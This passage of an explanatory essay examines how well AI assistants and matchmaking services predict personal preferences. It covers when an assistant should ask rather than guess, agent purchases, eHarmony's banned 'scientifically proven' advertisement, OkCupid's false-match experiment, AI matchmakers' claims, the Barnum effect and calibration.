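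The four facts improved the model's accuracy in predicting new ratings by people in its training data. An arbitrary number identifying each person improved accuracy much more, and combining the facts with that number added almost nothing. The facts were nearly useless for predicting ratings by people outside the training data.

Demographic facts can help a model predict a person's ratings because a combination of them can identify that person. If the data contain only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, the model can learn her habits from her earlier ratings and recognize her by that description. Orlikowski and colleagues found large gains for people with a unique combination but no consistent gains for people who shared a common one, which indicates that the model had learned about individuals and almost nothing about the groups they belonged to.

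The raters were all American and were judging texts, not choosing between an assistant's responses, but Ryan and colleagues found something similar for assistants. With their largest language model as the judge, demographic facts left accuracy on PRISM at 54%, while examples of the person's past choices raised it to 58%. Some demographic facts matter for particular requests, since a retired person and a schoolchild need different advice about saving money, but they are much less useful for predicting which of two sensible answers each would prefer.

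### When a question is worth its cost

An assistant that isn't sure what Ana wants can ask her. Let p be the chance that its best guess is right, L the loss to her if it is wrong, and c the cost of interrupting her. Guessing costs (1 − p) × L on average. If her answer settles the matter, asking costs only c, so the assistant should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

In an invented example, Ana would pay $2 to avoid being interrupted by her assistant. If the assistant has a 70% chance of guessing correctly what she wants, asking her is worthwhile when a mistake would cost her more than about 3.3 times that amount.

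| Decision | Loss if the guess is wrong | Average loss from guessing at 70% | Better choice | Guess only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant for an ordinary evening | $5 | $1.50 | Guess | 60% |
| Jacket she can return | $10 | $3 | Ask | 80% |
| Flight she can't cancel | $400 | $120 | Ask | 99.5% |

The same 70% is good enough for choosing the restaurant but far too low for choosing the flight. A wrong restaurant choice matters more in some cases, such as when Ana is allergic to shellfish or is taking her parents out for their anniversary, and the assistant should then ask her.

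An answer can also be useful more than once. If the assistant chooses 20 dinners with the same uncertainty each time, guessing costs $30 in total, while asking once costs $2. This applies to lasting facts, such as whether the user eats meat, but not to what she feels like eating tonight.

People's answers can also be wrong. If Ana's answer is right with probability q, asking her is worth (q − p) × L. With q at 80%, the restaurant question is worth only 50 cents, but the flight question is still worth $40. An assistant gains least by asking about close calls, where her answers are least reliable and mistakes do little harm.

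To decide whether to guess or ask, an assistant needs to estimate its chance of being right on each decision, not just on average, and the calculation fails if it is overconfident. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the model's confidence did help separate easy cases from hard ones. The model was right 84% of the time on the half of the comparisons where it was most confident, which implies about 62% on the other half. If a mistake were five times as bad for the user as being asked a question, an assistant with this accuracy would do better to guess on the confident half and ask about the rest than to always guess or always ask.

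### Agents that act for their users

This choice now arises when personal agents spend users' money. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can schedule meetings, arrange travel and handle other work tasks, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a way for Dots to pay, available at first to Pro subscribers in the United States, with a security check for every purchase. Users review the items and the total, choose a card, and approve the payment with their face or fingerprint, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026).

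By the calculation above, the assistant should check with Ana before buying the flight, but checking is excessive for a packet of the coffee she buys every week. Checking every purchase also guards against fraud and errors, though, which can justify it even when her taste isn't in doubt.

Approving a purchase is different from answering a question about what one wants. If the agent shows Ana one hotel and she approves it, she finds it acceptable, but she may have preferred another that she never saw. Her approval is also weak evidence of her preferences because, judging by the choice-blindness experiments, some users will probably approve things they wouldn't have picked. Choosing from two or three options takes Ana a little more time but reveals much more about her preferences.

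OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, which would leave the agent to decide when to ask. The safest decisions to delegate depend on facts the agent can look up, such as a user's shoe size, calendar or recent orders. Choosing a sofa is riskier because sofas are expensive, hard to return and a matter of taste, and few people have bought enough of them for an agent to learn which ones they like. A message sent in the user's name, such as a letter to a sister, may be even harder to undo if the agent guesses the wrong tone, and reading a draft first would take the user a minute.

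## What matchmaking services and assistants claim to know

A matchmaking service's mistakes are harder to detect than an agent's purchase of the wrong sofa, because customers never learn how they would have got on with the people the service didn't suggest. This makes it easy for companies to claim more than they know. The American dating site eHarmony used to state that 542 people married every day in the United States because of it. That is nearly 200,000 people a year, but customers can infer little about their own chances without knowing how many members the site had. If it had two million single members, about one in ten married that year, but if it had 20 million, only one in a hundred did. Some of them would also have married without the site.

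### What would show that matching works

*Online Dating* (Finkel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2012) reviewed dating sites' claims about their matching algorithms and found no convincing evidence that any site's algorithm led to better relationships than other ways of meeting. The sites kept their algorithms secret, so outside researchers couldn't test them.

The sites compared couples who met through them with couples who met elsewhere, but these comparisons had two flaws. First, people who pay for a service and complete a long questionnaire are probably more eager than most to find a partner, and eHarmony also rejected applicants it judged emotionally unhealthy. Its couples might therefore have been happier even if the algorithm had no effect. Second, customers who believe science has chosen someone for them may try harder with that person. They may also steer the conversation towards interests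 they already know they share, then take those interests as proof of compatibility.

Finkel and colleagues propose an experiment that would deal with both problems by assigning single people at random to four groups. The results in the last column are invented.

| Group | Treatment | In a relationship a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | Can't join until the study ends | 20% |
| Random partners | Hear that the algorithm chose their partners, but get random ones of a suitable age and education | 30% |
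| Screening only | Hear the same, but the algorithm only excludes people likely to be poor partners for anyone | 36% |
| Full algorithm | Get partners chosen for compatibility as well | 37% |

With these results, a company could truthfully advertise that its service nearly doubled people's chances of finding a relationship. But ten of the 17 extra points would come from meeting new people and expecting it to go well, six from screening, and only one from matching. Finkel and colleagues found no randomized experiment on any dating site or its matching procedure.

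They also doubted that the full algorithm could do much better than screening. A couple's future depends heavily on how they treat each other and on events such as illness or unemployment, and no service can measure these things before the couple meets. Some researchers had reported predicting divorce with over 80% accuracy, but they had fitted their formulas to couples whose outcomes they already knew. When Heyman and Slep built a formula from half of a survey sample and applied it to the other half, its success at identifying people who had been through a divorce fell from 65% to 21%.

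The review is old, and the later speed-dating analyses that support it are not independent of it, because Finkel and Eastwick worked on both. A company could still prove them wrong by running the experiment.

### The ruling on "scientifically proven" matching

In July 2017 eHarmony advertised a "scientifically proven matching system" on the London Underground. Lord Lipsey, who co-chaired a parliamentary group on statistics, complained to the regulator. The regulator ruled on 3 January 2018, according to International Business Times' *Can science help find love?*

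According to the ruling by the UK's Advertising Standards Authority, the company said it had developed its algorithm using data from more than 50,000 married couples in 23 countries. It submitted a patent and two published studies. A patent doesn't show that an algorithm finds people love, so the case depended on the studies.

One study surveyed 19,131 married Americans. Those who had met on eHarmony had the highest average satisfaction, but the result was not statistically significant. They had separated less often than couples from other dating sites, but more often than couples who had met through email or online communities. The other study found significantly happier marriages among eHarmony couples. However, it recruited those couples from people who had told eHarmony about their engagement or wedding after the company offered incentives for doing so, and happy couples are more likely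 to respond to such an offer.

The regulator also noted that neither study showed what share of eHarmony's users had found lasting love. Both began with married couples, so they left out everyone who had joined the site and stayed single. The regulator ruled that the claim was misleading and told eHarmony not to repeat it without adequate evidence that the site significantly increased users' chance of finding lasting love.

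That is a lower standard than the one Finkel and colleagues set. In the invented experiment, the site would meet it even by pairing people at random, because 30% of the randomly paired group found a relationship, compared with 20% on the waiting list. The ruling therefore means only that eHarmony hadn't shown that its service worked at all, not that its matching failed. eHarmony said it "respectfully disagrees", according to the BBC's *Dating website eHarmony's 'scientific' match ad banned*, and later returned with a reworded advertisement.

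### When a prediction changes the outcome

OkCupid, another dating site, ran a better test by deceiving its users. It shows each pair a match percentage based on their answers to its questions. Rudder (2014), one of the site's founders, reports in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* that pairs with higher percentages had longer conversations and exchanged contact details more often. He wondered whether this happened only because the site told people they were a good match.

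OkCupid showed some pairs false match percentages and counted how many first messages led to a conversation of at least four messages. These details come from Malysz (2016), in *OKCupid*, and Refinery29's *OkCupid Has Been Messing With Your Mind* (2014).

| True match | Displayed match | Chance of sending a first message | Chance that a first message led to a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 14.2% | 10% |
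| 30% | 90% | 16.9% | 17% |
| 90% | 30% | Not given | 16% |

The false label doubled the share of poorly matched pairs who had a conversation, from 1.4% to 2.9% (the product of the two chances in each row). Once someone had written, the label raised the chance of a conversation by seven points. A high true match raised it by six points, even when the site displayed 30%.

The second of those comparisons supports OkCupid's algorithm. Both groups saw the same low number, so it can't explain why the well-matched pairs talked more. The algorithm must have used information related to which pairs get on in messages, though some of that information may have reflected general popularity. Pairs who were well matched and knew it talked the most.

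Rudder concludes that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth". Refinery29 goes further and reports that a bad match labelled as good is more likely to connect than a good match labelled as bad. These claims are hard to assess because OkCupid didn't publish the number of messages. About 190 first messages in each group would be enough to distinguish 10% from 17%, but distinguishing 16% from 17% would take about 11,000.

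Commenters on Wade's (2014) article about the experiment objected to the missing numbers and to the use of four messages as the outcome, since people can exchange that many without ever meeting. The experiment doesn't show that the label made people like each other, because if OkCupid's percentages had usually been helpful, users had good reason to send a supposed 90% match a few more messages. One commenter on Rudder's post recalled sitting through two-hour dates with boring people because the site had rated them above 90%.

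Even so, the experiment shows how displaying a prediction can make it look more accurate than it is. A company can avoid this, without lying to anyone, by hiding the score from a random group of customers and checking whether the predictions still hold for them.

### What a 90% match is a percentage of

OkCupid's percentage was never the chance of anything. As Malysz explains, users gave each question a weight, from 0 points if it was irrelevant to 1, 10, 50 or 250 if it was mandatory. Suppose Dev's answers earn 83% of the points Ana assigned, and hers earn 91% of his. The program multiplies the two shares and takes the square root:

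√(0.83 × 0.91) = 0.87

The service lowers the match percentage for pairs who have answered few of the same questions, so two people with only two questions in common can't score above 50%. An 87% match means that two people gave most of the answers they wanted from each other, not that they have an 87% chance of liking each other.

To turn a score into a chance, a service needs to know how often dates succeed and how closely its scores are related to success. In the speed dates that Matz and colleagues studied, 23% of pairs matched, and GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.12 with matching. If the chance rises in a straight line with the score, then for a pair z standard deviations above average it is

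0.23 + 0.12 × √(0.23 × 0.77) × z = 0.23 + 0.05z

A pair that scores one standard deviation above average has about a 28% chance of matching. At two standard deviations, roughly the top 2% of pairs, the chance is about 33%. To reach 90%, a pair would have to score 13 standard deviations above average, which is far higher than any real pair scores.

A service could still call a pair "90% compatible" if it meant that they scored higher than 90% of pairs. Their chance of matching would then be only about 29%, which would probably surprise most customers.

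An increase from 23% to 33% has some value, since someone would need about three first dates on average to get a match instead of four. However, GPT-4 had the transcript of each date, an advantage that a service making its predictions beforehand would not have.

### What AI matchmakers promise

The newest services replace the questionnaire with a conversation. Axios' *AI wants to be your wingman* (2026) describes three of them. Joey interviews people by phone and introduces them by text message. Known has no profiles or swiping, and charges $15 to arrange a date. Its chief executive wants it to feel like an introduction from a friend who understands you very well and knows everybody in your city. Amata charges $20 and arranges about 2,000 first dates a month. People are using the service, but one that paired its customers at random could arrange just as many dates.

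SciMatch promises more, claiming in its app listing that it "reads facial compatibility to predict real chemistry". The idea resembles that of ScientificMatch, an earlier company that compared customers' immune-system genes and promised better sex lives and less cheating. Finkel and colleagues judged matching by genes premature at best. Overtone, a new company from the founder of the dating app Hinge, has been more cautious. Fortune (2025) reports that the company plans to use AI and voice tools but has given few details.

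Keeper (2025) gives the most specific figures. The company combines AI with human matchmakers, offers one match at a time, and tells customers that fewer than one person in a million fits them as well as their soulmate does. According to Keeper, both people accept 57% of its matches, half of those lead to a date, and 10% of first dates lead to marriage. It calls these results "significantly better than any other way you can date".

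If Keeper's figures are right, about one match in 35 leads to a marriage, which would be remarkable. But on another page, with figures from October 2025, Keeper claims that one first date in ten leads to a long-term relationship, which is much easier to achieve than a marriage. The trade publication Global Dating Insights reports the 10% as marriages or engagements during a test phase, and adds that Keeper hasn't disclosed how many matches it has made.

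The precision of the 10% figure depends on that missing number. Two marriages from 20 first dates would be consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 32%. With 20 marriages from 200 first dates, the range would be 6% to 15%.

Keeper's *Frequently asked questions* compares the company's one in ten with one in ten thousand on the best dating apps. Even if both figures are correct, the customers are very different. Some men who use Keeper sign a "marriage bounty" of up to $50,000, payable if they marry through the service, while many people on dating apps aren't looking for a spouse. Comparing eHarmony's couples with everyone else has the same problem.

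The soulmate claim doesn't fit the size of the service either. Global Dating Insights puts the number of full accounts at around 300,000. If fewer than one person in a million is right for each customer, most customers have no soulmate in the database.

Keeper (2026) also says that attraction is "not random". That may well be true, but something can have causes and still be impossible to predict from a questionnaire. For example, a questionnaire couldn't predict the joke that makes Ana relax on her date with Dev. To its credit, the company earns more when its customers marry. In *Decoding the science behind soulmates*, it also offers outside researchers its data and the chance to run experiments within the service, which could include the four-group experiment.

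### The best case for matchmakers

A matchmaking service can be useful even if it can't predict compatibility. Its clearest benefit is access to more people, which Finkel and colleagues regard as a major advantage of online dating, especially for those who otherwise meet few single people.

A large pool also makes a weak prediction more useful. By the formula above, Ana's chance of a match would be about 39% if a service could choose the highest-scoring of 1,000 possible dates for her. The gain would be smaller if the score mostly measured popularity, because the service would then want to send everyone to the same few people.

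Matchmaking services can also help by filtering on dealbreakers. A program can search thousands of profiles for someone who also wants children or is open to more than one relationship, and these facts matter even if they don't predict attraction. A service can exclude people with a history of violence, which few people could check for in a stranger they met at a party.

Services that arrange dates directly may also stop people from rejecting partners they would have enjoyed meeting. OkCupid once ran a blind-date app. According to Rudder, its users had a good time more or less regardless of how attractive their partner was, though the women who used it were as choosy about looks online as everyone else. The people who agreed to a blind date may have been unusually open-minded, and enjoying the date doesn't mean they wanted a relationship.

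Matchmaking services could learn from what happens on the dates. Amata checks in with its users afterwards, according to DatingNews, and Keeper asks its users what they liked and disliked. A few dates reveal little about one person's taste, but a service can pool feedback from all its users.

In the earlier invented example of thousands of tiny effects, a model trained on about a thousand speed dates could explain less than 1% of the variance in personal liking. At its current rate, Amata would collect data on 24,000 dates in a year, enough to explain about 13% of the variance in that example. It would have enough to explain 25% in under three years. These estimates assume that Amata's interviews record the traits that matter and that customers report honestly on every date. If attraction mostly arises during the meeting, a model trained on 24,000 dates would predict little better than one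 trained on a thousand.

Like any recommender, Amata would also have to arrange some dates that break its own rules to find out whether the rules are right.

### Why a vague description feels personal

Marie Lansley, a 36-year-old in San Francisco, talked to the AI voice of the matchmaking service Known for about 15 minutes, according to the South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026). When she said she wanted a serious relationship, it replied, "Divorced at 36. Yeah, you're not here to waste time." Axios reports that its emotional intelligence impressed her. Weeks later, Known sent her a match with a written summary of why the two might be compatible, but the man wasn't her type.

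One disappointing match is weak evidence against Known. The reply is more revealing because it repeats two facts she gave and adds a compliment that would suit almost anyone looking for a serious relationship. Such a remark can make a person feel understood even though it contains nothing new about them.

People tend to accept general descriptions as accurate accounts of their own personalities, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. In 1948 Bertram Forer gave 39 psychology students a personality test. A week later he gave them all the same description, taken mostly from an astrology book but supposedly based on each student's results. They rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5 on average.

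Statements of this kind seem accurate because they are true of nearly everyone or cover both possibilities, such as being outgoing at some times and reserved at others. Readers make them personal by remembering an occasion that fits. If Ana reads that she sometimes doubts her decisions, she may think of the job she nearly took last spring and conclude that the assistant understands her. Readers also agree more easily when a statement flatters them.

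A user's agreement is therefore a poor test of accuracy. Suppose half of an assistant's descriptions come from real evidence about the user and half are generic. If 95% of users agree with the real ones and 85% with the generic ones, Ana's agreement raises the chance that hers is real only from 50% to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) = 53%

A better test is to show her five descriptions, hers and four written for other people, and ask which is hers. If hers is generic, she would pick it about 20% of the time. If people recognize a description specific to them 60% of the time, a correct choice raises the chance that hers is specific from 50% to 75%. A similar test showed that most of the apparent accuracy of the personas in the study by Ryan and colleagues wasn't specific to the individual.

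Satisfaction with advice has the same weakness. In *Do LLMs Give Good Romantic Relationship Advice?*, participants were highly satisfied with relationship advice from language models, and those who were more satisfied also rated the models as more reliable and helpful. Participants' general attitude towards language models improved after they read the advice. These ratings show that participants liked the advice, but don't show whether it was right. Someone who likes an answer will tend to call it reliable, so the two ratings aren't separate evidence.

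Relationship advice also concerns a second person. If Ana asks an assistant why Dev has gone quiet, it has only her account and may give a convincing explanation that Dev would reject. Ana could be satisfied with the explanation even if it were wrong, so to judge the advice, researchers would need to ask Dev what he was thinking or follow the couple to find out whether things improved.

### What an accurate claim would include

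A better check on an assistant is its calibration, or how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. If only 70% of the guesses it makes with 90% confidence are right, its overconfidence can affect what it does as well as what it says. In the earlier jacket example, a mistake costs Ana $10 and a question costs her $2. The assistant would expect a guess to cost her $1 on average, so it would guess instead of asking, but guessing would actually cost her $3 on average.

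Calibration is not enough by itself. A dating service that gave every pair a 23% chance would be perfectly calibrated if 23% of them matched, but it would be no help in choosing between them. A useful claim also has to improve on a baseline. For Ana and Dev, a service could say:

*Of the new customers we introduced last year, 23% of pairs both wanted to meet again. Among pairs who scored as high as you two, it was 33%.*

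This statement names the outcome, so Ana won't mistake it for a forecast of marriage. It gives her a probability she can compare with the usual one, based on people whose results the company hadn't used to build its formula. The company should also report how well popularity alone predicts a match. If pairs as popular as Ana and Dev matched 32% of the time, only one of the ten extra points would reflect anything specific to the two of them.

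Sometimes the accurate answer is "I don't know". Say Ana has only ever asked an assistant for recipes, and now asks whether she would enjoy living in Lisbon. The assistant can describe the city and what most people like about it, but has no basis for telling her how she would feel. A language model can still easily write a confident paragraph about her love of good food and sunshine, and she might well agree with it.

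A service can also make the opposite mistake and treat its customers as unknowable. Stated ideals add little to predictions of attraction, but that is no reason to introduce Ana to men who want children after she has said she doesn't. She may know what she wants from her life even if she can't predict whom she will find attractive.

A stated preference is also a request, and a service can respect it without proof that it predicts the person's happiness. Keeper promises that a customer's clear preferences will override its matching rules, which is sensible for preferences about children or religion but less so for a minimum height. Assistants can respect requests in the same way. In several tests, data about individual users barely improved predictions of which response they would choose, but an assistant doesn't need a prediction if Ana asks for short answers. It should keep its answers short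 until she asks for something else.
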